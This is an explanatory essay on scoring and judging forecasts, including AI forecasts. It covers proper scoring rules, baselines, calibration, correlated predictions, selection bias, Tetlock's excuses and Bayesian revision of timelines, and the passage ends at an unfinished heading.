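At the end of 2026, nobody knows which year to enter in that table. Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They call such observations right-censored, meaning that the event, if it comes at all, will come after the last date observed. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) treats the forecast in the same way as the data. The grader combines all the probability after today into one outcome, "not yet", and then scores the forecast.

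With the log score, this means taking the logarithm of the probability the forecaster placed on "not yet". At the end of 2026 that was 70% for A and 95% for B, so the scores are again −0.36 and −0.05. With the ranked score, it means adding up the squared gaps only as far as today. The first two rows of the table add up to 0.10 for A and 0.003 for B. If the milestone still hasn't been reached at the end of 2028, the totals will be 0.54 and 0.04.

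B is well ahead on these interim scores, but they don't depend on how either forecast divides its remaining probability among later years. A would have scored the same at the end of 2026 with the remaining 70% all on 2027 or all on "never". In *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) prove that the log version is strictly proper when the event eventually happens in every case, but warn that this can fail when observation stops before the event. Jonkers and colleagues use a score with a fixed cut-off date, which remains proper but tests the forecast only up to that date.

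The cut-off is easy to get wrong. *Countdown Regression* (2018) introduced a ranked score that stops at today if the event has not happened, but continues through all later dates if it has. The paper described this score as proper, but *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) showed that it is not. Dates after today count only if the event has already happened, so forecasters score best by claiming that the event is certain to happen by tomorrow if it has not happened by today. Using the same last date in both cases removes that incentive.

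Forecasters who can revise their numbers may also be able to exploit the scoring rule. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole time that a question is open. Its example is whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, a question that can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only in 2030. If the average stopped when the question resolved, forecasters could raise their scores by predicting nearly 100% at first and lowering the number later. Metaculus therefore gives a score of zero for the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date, so people who were right can end up with surprisingly small scores.

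### Comparing a forecast with a baseline

A Brier score of 0.09 is impressive on a hard question but poor on an easy one. To allow for difficulty, graders compare the forecaster's score with that of a baseline, a forecast that needed no special insight. Common baselines are an equal chance for every outcome, no change from the present, a continuation of the recent trend, and a crowd's average or median forecast.

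Brier scored ten rain forecasts at 0.19 on his 0-to-2 scale. Someone who had given a typical 20% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.44. A skill score expresses the improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement:

skill = (baseline's score − forecaster's score) / (baseline's score − perfect score)

A perfect Brier score is 0, so the skill here is 0.25/0.44, or 0.57. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is equal to the baseline, and a negative number is worse than the baseline. *Kairosis* (2024) applies the same formula to log scores.

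The baseline can decide whether a forecast looks good. Suppose that these four were available for the milestone by the end of 2026:

| Baseline | Its probability | Its Brier score | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 60% | 0.36 | +0.27 |
| Equal chances | 50% | 0.25 | +0.16 |
| Recent trend | 20% | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| No change | 0% | 0.00 | −0.09 |

A's forecast beat the crowd's but did worse than a straight-line extrapolation of the trend would have, so how good it looks depends on the baseline. The best protection against a selective comparison is to name the baseline in advance or to report several.

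The last column uses simple differences, as does *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which subtracts each forecaster's Brier score from that of the median of the 11 preceding forecasts. Differences keep the score proper because the forecaster's answer cannot change the baseline. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill ratios are generally improper. On a single question with a 20% baseline, the grader divides the forecaster's Brier score by 0.04 if the event does not happen and by 0.64 if it does. Dividing by 0.04 penalizes a high probability so heavily that a forecaster who believes 30% would do best to say about 3%. With many independent forecasts, the gain from such hedging becomes negligible.

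Whether a forecast's score looks good or bad can depend on what it is compared with. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, including experts in the subject and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The log scores of those probabilities are −3.77 and −2.45, both far worse than the −0.69 for a forecast of 50%. The experts still did well compared with the superforecasters, because they had given the outcome nearly four times as much probability.

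Across the 38 questions that had resolved, individual participants were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, but no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule is hard to beat on such questions, but it would have failed completely on the Olympiad.

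A crowd can also be a very hard baseline to beat. Metaculus used to compare forecasters with its Community Prediction, a median of everyone's forecasts, and most people had negative scores, which many found demoralising. The site's newer Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and each other forecaster's, multiplied by 100, so the average across forecasters is always zero. If A and B were the only entrants, A's Peer score on the missed milestone would be −31. A would score +49 on the site's Baseline score, which gives 0 for a 50% forecast and 100 for a perfect one.

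### What one score cannot show

If an event forecast at 30% does not happen, that alone is not evidence of error. A's forecast implied an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, so the actual score of 0.09 was better than A had reason to expect. If the milestone had arrived, A would have received a worse score of 0.49, which an accurate forecaster should expect on three in ten forecasts of 30%.

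B's better score does not prove that B judged the chance better. B would have received the same 0.0025 if the true chance had been 40% and the milestone had been narrowly missed. Extreme forecasts make this problem worse, because someone who gives 0% to everything gets a perfect score on each event that does not happen. When Metaculus tried ranking its users by average Peer score, the leaders had been extremely lucky on fewer than five questions.

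Even a long series of forecasts can leave doubt about which forecaster is better. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) considers two forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by about 10 percentage points. Over 100 questions, their average Brier scores must differ by more than 0.02 before equal ability becomes highly implausible. Checking calibration also takes many forecasts.

A single score is most informative when the forecaster was nearly certain and wrong. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 0% chance, the forecast was definitely an error. A forecast of 2.3% could just be unlucky, but an accurate forecaster would be that unlucky only about once in 43 such forecasts.

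## Judging a record of many forecasts

Luck can decide the score on one question, but it matters less over many. Suppose the milestone was one of 20 questions that forecaster A answered at the start of 2025, all due by the end of 2026, and that A used only four different probabilities:

| A's stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0 | 0% |
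| 30% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 70% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| All | 20 | 8 | 40% |

This is a calibration table. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster with a very long record, the first and last columns would match. A's frequency is 10 percentage points below the stated probability in every row, as one would expect from someone who habitually expects things to happen sooner than they do.

Real forecasters use many more values, so graders have to group them. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes how psychologists do this. They ask someone for a series of forecasts, such as the chance of winning the current hand of bridge, and sort the answers into ten bins from 0–10% to 90–100%. Then they plot how often the event happened in each bin against the bin's midpoint. The closer the points are to the diagonal, the better calibrated the person is. With only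 20 questions, each bin would hold two answers on average, which is too few to judge calibration.

### Splitting the Brier score

A's average Brier score over the 20 questions is 0.15. It has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + inherent uncertainty

- Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency, counting each question once. Every gap in A's table is 0.1, so this part is 0.01.
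- Discrimination is the average squared gap between each row's frequency and the overall frequency of 40%. The gaps are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, which gives 0.10.
- Inherent uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency. Here it is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. Someone who knew that 8 of the 20 events would happen, but had no idea which, would get this score by answering 40% every time.

The sum is 0.01 − 0.10 + 0.24 = 0.15. The split is exact if the forecasts in each row are identical, and approximate if the grader grouped different values together.

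A's calibration error had little effect on the score. Subtracting 10 points from every forecast would have improved it only from 0.15 to 0.14, and readers who noticed the pattern could make that correction themselves. They could not have corrected poor discrimination this way. If A had answered 50% to everything, no uniform correction would have shown which events were more likely.

Inherent uncertainty depends on the questions, not the forecaster, so an average Brier score means little without a baseline from the same questions.

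### Calibration without knowledge

In *Calibeating* (2023), Foster and Hart use a two-part version of the split, combining discrimination and inherent uncertainty into one "refinement" score. Their example is a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both have a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, respectively.

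The second forecaster had to know that it rains on half of all days. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing even that. Given enough questions, a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can bring the stated probabilities as close as they like to the observed frequencies, whatever sequence of events occurs.

Randomising is necessary because any predictable forecaster will fail on some sequence of events. For example, it might rain on exactly the days when the forecast is below 50% and stay dry on all the others. A forecaster can avoid this using only their own past record. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days with a 40% forecast, and on less than 50% of the days with a 50% forecast. The forecaster picks one of those two numbers at random for tomorrow, choosing the odds so that neither rain nor dry weather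 is likely to make the record much worse.

The method needs a long series of questions, so a public forecaster with a few dozen predictions can't use it. A cruder trick works on short records. Suppose five of a forecaster's ten predictions at 90% have failed. The forecaster then adds 40 events that are practically certain to happen and gives those 90% too. Once they happen, 45 of the 50 predictions have come true, and the forecaster's 90% predictions are perfectly calibrated.

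Foster and Hart conclude that graders looking for expertise should use the Brier score instead of calibration alone. This is right, but the padding also improves the average Brier score, from 0.41 to 0.09. The 0.09 is all inherent uncertainty, and the forecasts show no discrimination. So the grader should look at the components of the score as well as the total, or compare the forecaster with other people who answered the same questions.

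### How many questions it takes

The apparent overestimation in A's table is only weak evidence of poor calibration. Even if all of A's probabilities had been exactly right, there would have been about a 19% chance that eight or fewer of the 20 events happened.

A record of ten forecasts can make a forecaster look better or worse calibrated than they are, even when the forecasts are confident. A calibrated forecaster who says 90% ten times gets seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. A forecaster whose 90% predictions come true only 70% of the time still gets eight or more right about 38% of the time, a record most readers would see nothing wrong with.

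Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how many questions are enough. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the forecaster's 90% predictions come true 90% of the time and that they come true 70% of the time. Each hit multiplies the odds in favor of the first view by 0.9/0.7, or 1.29. Each miss multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or one third, so it takes more than four hits to make up for a miss. If the forecaster really is right 90% of the time, the average change in the logarithm of the odds is

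0.9 × ln(1.29) + 0.1 × ln(0.33) ≈ 0.116 per question

To favor "right 90% of the time" by 20 to 1, the reader needs a total of ln 20, or about 3.0. At an average of 0.116 per question, that takes about 26 questions. But a forecaster whose true rate is 90% still has nearly an even chance of falling short of 20 to 1 after 26 questions. If the true rate is 70%, the evidence builds up a little faster, and the reader needs about 20 questions to favor 70% by 20 to 1.

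Smaller errors take much longer to find. The gap in the last row of A's table was between 90% and 80%, and telling those two apart at odds of 20 to 1 takes about 82 questions. A forecaster who published ten predictions a year at 90% would need about eight years to make that many.

### Predictions that share an assumption

This arithmetic assumes that the questions are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the others, but predictions about AI are often related. Suppose a forecaster makes 20 predictions about the next two years, covering test scores, sales of AI products and spending on data centers, and gives each a 50% chance. All of them depend on whether AI models keep improving at the recent rate, which the forecaster also gives a 50% chance. Each prediction has an 85% chance of coming true if the models keep up that rate and a 15% chance if they don't.

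The forecaster will probably get about 17 hits or about 3. A reader who sees three hits and assumes independence will conclude that the forecaster is hopeless, because 20 independent events at 50% would produce three or fewer hits only once in about 780 tries. The real chance of three or fewer hits was about one in three, even though every stated probability was correct.

The correlation between any two of these predictions is about 0.5. For n predictions with the same correlation r between each pair, the equivalent number of independent predictions is

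n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula gives the number of independent results whose average would be equally precise. For 20 predictions with a correlation of 0.5, it gives 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more predictions hardly helps, since the result can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 here. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes 20 predictions equivalent to only about seven independent ones. If the correlation is above roughly 0.04, no number of predictions will be equivalent to 26 independent ones.

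Nobody can measure r accurately from a short record, so a grader has to judge which predictions depend on the same thing. Keenable's August 2026 list, *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, contains 44 failed predictions by 30 people. Six are by Elon Musk, including a coast-to-coast autonomous drive for 2017, a million robotaxis for 2020, and full self-driving without hands on the wheel by 2020. All three depended on self-driving software being nearly ready, so counting them as three separate errors about technology exaggerates the evidence. But a prediction made after an earlier one failed still adds evidence, because it shows whether the forecaster learned from the first miss.

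### Who chose the predictions

Keenable collected only failures, so the list can't show how often anyone is wrong. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 90% to each of 100 events, about ten of them won't happen, and a critic could publish those ten as a list of confident mistakes. Any list compiled to make a case about one person has the same problem, including the researcher Ben Garfinkel's list of early predictions by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

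Some entries on Keenable's list are not clear failures. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made an explicitly probabilistic forecast, but Keenable grades only the early dates he had called plausible. Keenable also counts Amodei's twelve-month statement about code as a failure, though it was too hedged to resolve.

Only two of the 44 predictions were too pessimistic about AI. This could mean that people who make predictions about AI are usually too optimistic, but sceptics may also be less likely to set deadlines. Someone who says that machines will never truly understand language cannot appear on a list of missed deadlines, and neither can someone who makes no predictions. Comparing people by their misses therefore favours those who never said anything checkable.

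Selection also affects whose forecasts get heard. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* discusses why entrepreneurs tend to overestimate demand for their products. Noisy but unbiased estimates can produce this pattern without overconfidence, the usual explanation. People start companies when their estimates happen to be too high and stay out when they are too low, so a researcher who studies only founders finds mostly overestimates. Something similar may happen with AI, since the people who expect it soonest have the most reason to write about it. If so, published forecasts could be too early on average even if the field as a whole had no bias.

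Successes are just as easy to select. If 100 people each make ten predictions by tossing a coin, on average about one of them will get nine or ten right. That person may become well known as a forecaster.

The best protection against cherry-picking is to set a rule for which forecasts count before looking at the results, such as including every dated prediction in a forecaster's newsletters for a given year. The same rule should apply to anyone the forecaster is compared with.

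### A hit rate without probabilities

The State of AI Report, an annual review of AI research, business and policy, has an unusually complete forecasting record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades all of them. Of the 69 graded predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

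The authors grade every prediction, so no failures are left out. Readers would get a very different impression from State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, which describes ten of the hits and one partial hit, although it also gives the full count.

The authors gave no probabilities for their 69 predictions, so the hit rate alone cannot show whether they were overconfident. If partial hits count as misses, their average Brier score would be 0.25 if they thought each prediction was 50% likely and 0.35 if they thought each was 80% likely.

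Even if all 13 partial hits counted in full, the hit rate would be 67%. Independent predictions that were each 80% likely would have a hit rate that low less than 1% of the time, so the record is strong evidence against treating a typical prediction in the report as 80% likely. With 69 predictions, the underlying strict hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 60%.

A hit rate also doesn't measure how hard the predictions were. State of AI Report argues that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of its predictions concern events that rarely happen. If the average chance had been 20%, about 14 hits would be expected, and 33 would be extremely impressive. But its *AI predictions for 2027*, which lists every prediction and verdict, includes several hits that were closer to predictions of no change. Two examples are that competitors would fail to make a meaningful dent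 in Nvidia's position in the chip market, and that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019, when the leader, Waymo, drove 1.45 million. These count the same as the much bolder 2024 prediction that an open-source model would overtake OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests, which also came true. Without a baseline probability for each prediction, nobody can tell how much skill the 48% hit rate reflects.

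The authors sometimes judge their own predictions generously. In 2021 they predicted that a model with a tenth of the parameters would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. They called this a hit, although the model they cited had about a fifth of the parameters and scored 89.53% instead of 90.88%. They also predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the main US chart or Spotify's top hits of 2024, and called it a hit because one song reached number 27 in Germany and another had "already" succeeded. A third prediction was that a large AI company would acquire a chip company, but they broadened this to "acquires or builds" in the following year's edition and called it a hit. Counting these three predictions as misses would lower the hit rate to 43%. Outsiders can make this correction because the authors publish a reason for every verdict.

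Breaking the record down by topic or year leaves few predictions in each group. The forecasters say they were better at predicting what technology companies would do than what dealmakers and governments would do. In their July 2026 analysis, the four predictions about geopolitics scored 38% with half credit for partial hits, but one more hit in place of a miss would have raised the figure to 63%. Predictions about policy, which also involve governments, scored 67%, slightly better than those about research. The most recent year had the lowest strict hit rate, with two hits out of ten, but one poor year in eight isn't very surprising.

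The overall hit rate is a poor guide to any particular prediction. The nine open predictions for 2027 include US AI labs launching cyberdefense products and an AI-led attack stealing the complete weights of a leading model, which are surely not equally likely. Another is just "AGI 2027" (artificial general intelligence), with no criterion for judging whether it came true. If each prediction came with a probability, readers could make a calibration table and use a crowd's forecast from the same day as a baseline.

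### When a bold prediction comes true

People often judge a forecaster by one famous success instead of the whole record. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who take all the evidence into account seldom predict extreme events, because such events are rare. Forecasters who overreact to a promising sign predict them often, so they make more mistakes but also get most of the spectacular successes.

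An invented example shows how this can happen. Five of 100 new products will become huge hits. Early sales look promising for four of those five, but also for 19 of the other 95. A careful forecaster works out that a product with promising sales has only a 4 in 23 chance, or 17%, of becoming a hit, and so never predicts one. This forecaster is right about 95 of the 100 products. An excitable forecaster predicts a hit whenever early sales look promising, and is right about only 80. But the excitable forecaster correctly predicts four of the five hits, while the careful one predicts none.

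Denrell and Fang tested the idea on professional economists, using the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasts. *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) reports that they took predictions by roughly 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted as extreme any outcome at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall. *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, missed the actual figures by an average of 41.5%, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, ranked first in the survey for 2005 after forecasting higher growth and inflation. Sohn had raised those forecasts partly because a company said it couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the previous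 two rankings, Sohn had been 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Two laboratory experiments gave results consistent with the model. Participants who made wild but successful bets were on average the worst predictors, and others remembered them for their successes.

The field data are less conclusive than they appear in the story. A reviewer on the trading blog Daily Speculations objects that three years is a short period, and that the measure of extreme success is almost bound to correlate with large errors. The reported correlation was 0.53. The second objection partly restates the theory, since Denrell and Fang argue that people who make many extreme forecasts will have both more successes and larger errors. The short period is a more serious problem, because all the economists were forecasting the same few half-yearly periods, so their results were far from independent. A period with a severe recession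 might have favored the people with extreme forecasts.

Forecasters may make extreme forecasts for reasons other than poor judgment. Denrell says the survey was a good test because its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic. But Mitchell and Pearce, who studied interest rate and exchange rate forecasts from the same panel, found evidence consistent with independent forecasters making more radical predictions than those employed by financial institutions. Someone who works alone may gain more from standing out. A forecast that someone exaggerates for publicity is no more reliable than one that comes from poor judgment.

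The result applies only partly to people who forecast AI. Denrell limits it to fields where luck has a large effect on outcomes, such as trading and starting companies, unlike sprinting, where the winner is reliably one of the most skilled. Predictions about which company will dominate or when a deal will close are probably more like trading. But some other AI quantities, such as the computing power companies use for training, have followed fairly steady trends for years. A forecaster who extends such a trend may be far from the consensus without overreacting to anything, and can be right repeatedly if the consensus is slow to adjust. Cautious forecasts about AI can also be badly wrong, as with the superforecasters' 2.3% for a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

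Denrell's claim that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all" is therefore too strong for AI. A reader first needs to know how many bold predictions the forecaster made. Four successes out of five would be excellent evidence of skill, but the excitable forecaster's four out of 23 was no better than forecasting from the early sales figures alone. Keohane's main example is the economist Nouriel Roubini, who predicted the 2008 recession and later made several bad forecasts about oil and share prices. Keohane describes three of those failures but doesn't give Roubini's whole record, which a reader would need to judge his skill.

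Stating the forecasts as probabilities would have solved most of the problem in the invented example. If the careful forecaster had given 17% to each product with promising early sales and about 1% to the rest, the average Brier score would have been 0.043. The excitable forecaster, who called four of the five hits but in effect gave every product either 100% or 0%, would have scored 0.20. Someone who ignored the sales figures and gave every product 5% would have scored 0.0475, far better than the excitable forecaster.

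## Finding the cause of a miss and revising the forecast

Scores and hit rates measure how far off a forecaster was, but not why. Anyone revising a later forecast needs the reason, because the same miss can justify moving a date by one year, by four years or hardly at all. Most misses have one or more of five causes:

| Cause | Evidence that would show it | Effect on the later forecast |
|---|---|---|
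| Chance | The stated probability left real room for a miss, and the things the event depended on went roughly as expected | Remove the dates that have passed and change nothing else |
| Wrong speed | Progress went in the expected direction but fell further behind the forecast each year | Stretch all the remaining waiting times |
| Wrong starting measurement | Progress ran at the expected rate, and a new check of the starting point gives a different value | Move the later dates by a fixed amount |
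| Wrong mechanism | The expected causes arrived but the effect did not | Rebuild the forecast, since moving the dates is not enough |
| Prevention | People took specific steps because of the warning, and the event still happened where nobody took them | Keep the estimate of the underlying danger, and forecast whether the precautions will last |

Either a wrong growth rate or a wrong starting measurement can often explain a single late result. Suppose a forecaster believes at the start of 2025 that AI models can complete software tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. The models should then reach 16-hour tasks by the end of 2026 and 256-hour tasks by the end of 2028. But by the end of 2026, they have reached only four-hour tasks.

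| | Start of 2025 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | Date of 256-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | End of 2028 |
| Speed was wrong (doubles yearly) | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | End of 2032 |
| Starting measurement was wrong | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | End of 2029 |

The later date slips by four years, to 2032, if the speed was wrong, but by only one, to 2029, if the starting measurement was wrong. Amodei's late prediction about code left the same ambiguity. A measurement from partway through usually helps to identify the error, and here that would be the figure for the end of 2025. A forecaster who still can't tell which was wrong should put some probability around 2029 and some around 2032. Choosing 2030 or 2031 as a compromise would put the most probability on years that neither explanation points to.

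To test for a wrong mechanism, the forecaster must check the cause separately from the effect. Suppose someone predicts that an AI model will pass a legal exam because its developer will use ten times as much computing power. If the model fails and the developer used only twice as much, the forecaster was mostly wrong about the budget, and the theory that computing power improves legal reasoning remains untested. If the developer used ten times as much and the score barely improved, every later forecast based on that theory becomes doubtful.

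Prevention is the easiest cause to claim without evidence, because forecasters can credit their own warning whenever something bad doesn't happen. If someone warns that criminals will break into hospitals with outdated software, and most hospitals then update it, comparing them with the hospitals that didn't gives a rough test of the warning. Stating the condition in the original forecast is even better, for example by giving a 60% chance of a major break-in if hospitals do nothing and 10% if they update.

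### Tetlock's catalogue of excuses

In the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on almost 20 years of asking experts to forecast political and economic events. Many of those who missed had an explanation ready. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, lists seven kinds. Each is sometimes a fair account of what happened:

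| Excuse | When it is legitimate |
|---|---|
| The test was flawed | The criteria were unclear, or the forecast had a condition that nobody met |
| An unlikely outside shock intervened | The shock had nothing to do with the forecaster's theory, and the stated probability left room for shocks |
| It nearly happened | A near miss was more likely if the forecaster's theory was right than if a rival theory was |
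| Only the timing was off | The event has since happened or is measurably closer, and the forecaster moves the later dates too |
| The future is hopelessly unpredictable | The forecaster's original probabilities already reflected this |
| It was the right mistake | The forecaster was defending a decision, such as issuing a warning, where a false alarm costs less than a missed danger |
| It was bad luck | The forecaster gave the actual outcome a substantial chance and has a calibrated record |

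Tetlock placed the experts on a scale from "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, to "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. Hedgehogs relied more on these excuses after serious mistakes. They also changed their minds less. Tetlock compared how far each group moved with how far Bayes' rule said they should have moved:

| | Share of the required change after a miss | Share after a hit |
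|---|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | 19% | 80% |
| Foxes | 59% | 60% |

The foxes updated their beliefs slowly but evenly after successes and failures, while the hedgehogs learned a lot from their successes and little from their failures. According to Collins, in some exercises in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, the hedgehogs even revised their beliefs in the wrong direction.

Experts were just as one-sided about near misses. They commonly said their own prediction had nearly come true, but Collins notes that almost nobody made the same allowance for other people. Some who had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian pointed out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. The coup is evidence that the hardliners were strong, but a forecaster who counts it should also discount predictions that only just came true, and few people look for those.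 Tetlock tried giving partial credit for near misses. This helped the hedgehogs because they had more misses, but LeCompte reports that only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap with the foxes.

An outside shock is a weaker excuse for a miss when the forecaster was more confident. Someone who gives an event a 95% chance is claiming that all the ways it could fail, including ones nobody has thought of, add up to 5%. A forecaster who said 60% left a 40% chance of failure, which may easily cover the same shock.

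Some hedgehogs said that the deadlines for the questions were too early and that irreversible trends would eventually prove them right. But their ideologies differed so much that only a few of them could be right about those trends. The same excuse is common in arguments about AI, where enthusiasts and sceptics can both say that they will be proved right in the long run.

Many experts also remembered giving a higher probability to what happened than they had. People who think they were right have no reason to change anything. The Long Now Foundation's *Ignore confident forecasters* (2007), a summary of a talk by Tetlock, calls this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure" because experts kept their theories however events turned out. A partial remedy is to write down, before the deadline, the probability and how much the later forecast will change if the event does not happen.

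### Festinger's failed prophecy and the challenge to it

*When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, shaped the popular idea that a failed prediction makes believers more committed. They and several paid observers joined a small group led by Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who expected flying saucers to rescue the group just before a great flood on 21 December 1954. In their account, the group had done little to attract followers beforehand, but when neither the saucers nor the flood arrived, it announced that its goodness had saved the world and began eagerly seeking publicity and converts. The book also helped to launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which concerns how people deal with conflicting beliefs.

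In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed files from Festinger's papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months. According to the book, none of the more than fifty editors and publishers who received an August 1954 letter about the prophecy printed it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September.

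The researchers also influenced what they were supposed to be observing. Martin had told Riecken that he was "the favorite son of the Most God". On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. He then came back and declared that his doubts were gone. It was only after this that Martin wrote the message saying the flood had been called off. She later recanted, and the group dissolved.

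Kelly cites four later studies, of Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses, none of which reproduced the book's finding. Other scholars of religion have been more impressed by how well groups survive. In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, Melton argued that times of testing tend to strengthen them. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find and study than defunct ones, the same selection problem that makes lucky forecasters look skilled, and that two of Melton's five examples fell apart immediately.

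*Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025) quotes a passage from the news site The Debrief, which says not everyone accepts that Kelly has overturned the older view. The evidence seems strong enough to stop citing Martin's group as proof that people double down, since one of the researchers helped produce the behaviour they reported. But it doesn't show that people readily give up failed beliefs. Kelly notes that some of Martin's followers stayed in the same UFO-believing circles, and laboratory research on cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on this case. Tetlock's experts are a closer comparison for forecasters, and most of them changed their minds too little rather than doubling down or recanting.

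### Revising the dates after a deadline passes

Even a forecaster who finds no fault in their reasoning has to remove the dates that have passed, as forecaster A did. In a second invented case, the forecaster published the middle column before 2026 began, and the event did not happen that year:

| By the end of | Original probability | Probability after no event in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20% | – |
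| 2027 | 38% | 22.5% |
| 2028 | 52% | 40% |
| 2029 | 62% | 52.5% |
| 2030 | 70% | 62.5% |

For 2029, the calculation is (62 − 20)/80, or 52.5%. The median moves from 2028 to 2029, even though the forecaster's views about the world have not changed.

If nothing happens in 2027 either, the median moves again, to 2030. The forecaster can put the event about three years away for several years running without being inconsistent, because the chance they give each year, if the event has not happened before then, is always between 20% and 23%.

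The longer that pattern continues, the more it counts against the forecaster. If the chance really were 21% a year, the probability of waiting ten years or more would be only about 9%. A forecaster who is still saying "about three years" after ten years has probably overestimated the yearly chance.

How far a miss moves the forecast date depends on how the forecast distributes probability over future dates. In forecaster A's table, two years without the milestone moved the median by five years, because much of A's remaining probability was spread thinly over distant years. But for a nearly finished building, a missed opening date may move the expected date by only a few weeks.

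### Weighing a fast hypothesis against a slow one

Removing past dates doesn't help when the early prediction was about a different event, such as a test the forecaster expected AI models to pass along the way. The forecaster then needs hypotheses that connect that event to the one being forecast.

Suppose a forecaster considers "fast" and "slow" progress equally likely at first. Models had an 80% chance of passing the test by the deadline if progress was fast and a 30% chance if it was slow. No model passes. The chance of that was 20% under "fast" and 70% under "slow", so

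probability of "fast" = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.10/0.45 ≈ 22%

If full automation of some job by 2032 has a 90% chance under "fast" and a 20% chance under "slow", the forecaster's overall probability for it falls from 55% to 36%. This assumes the test matters only as evidence about which hypothesis is right.

It also helps to know how close the models came. Under "fast", the 20% chance of failure might be 15% for a near miss and 5% for a clear one. Under "slow", the 70% chance might be 10% for a near miss and 60% for a clear one. "It nearly happened" would then be a good argument for "fast", because a near miss would raise its probability from 50% to 60% even though the prediction failed. A clear miss would lower it to 8%.

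This method can only shift probability among the listed hypotheses. If progress was fast but the test was badly designed, the forecaster will conclude that progress was slow unless the list includes a bad test as a possible cause of the miss. The forecaster therefore needs to identify the possible causes before calculating new probabilities.

Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice, once as time that has passed and again as a refuted hypothesis. Forecaster A's original figures of 30% by the end of 2026 and 60% by the end of 2030 could have come from an equal mix of two hypotheses:

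| Probability of the milestone | Fast | Slow | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| By the end of 2030 | 90% | 30% | 60% |

When the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2026, the probability of "fast" drops from 50% to 36%. The chance of arrival in 2027–2030 is now 40/50, or 80%, under "fast" and 20/90, or 22%, under "slow". Weighting these by 36% and 64% gives 43%. A gets the same result by removing the first two years from the mixed forecast, because that simple division already shifts weight towards "slow".

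Applying the new weights to the table's original figures gives 24% by 2026 and 51% by 2030. Removing the first two years from those figures counts the miss twice and wrongly gives 36% instead of 43%. A should go below 43% only because of evidence that the milestone's absence did not already imply, such as a slowdown in the measurements leading up to it.

### Greenblatt's revisions in 2025 and 2026

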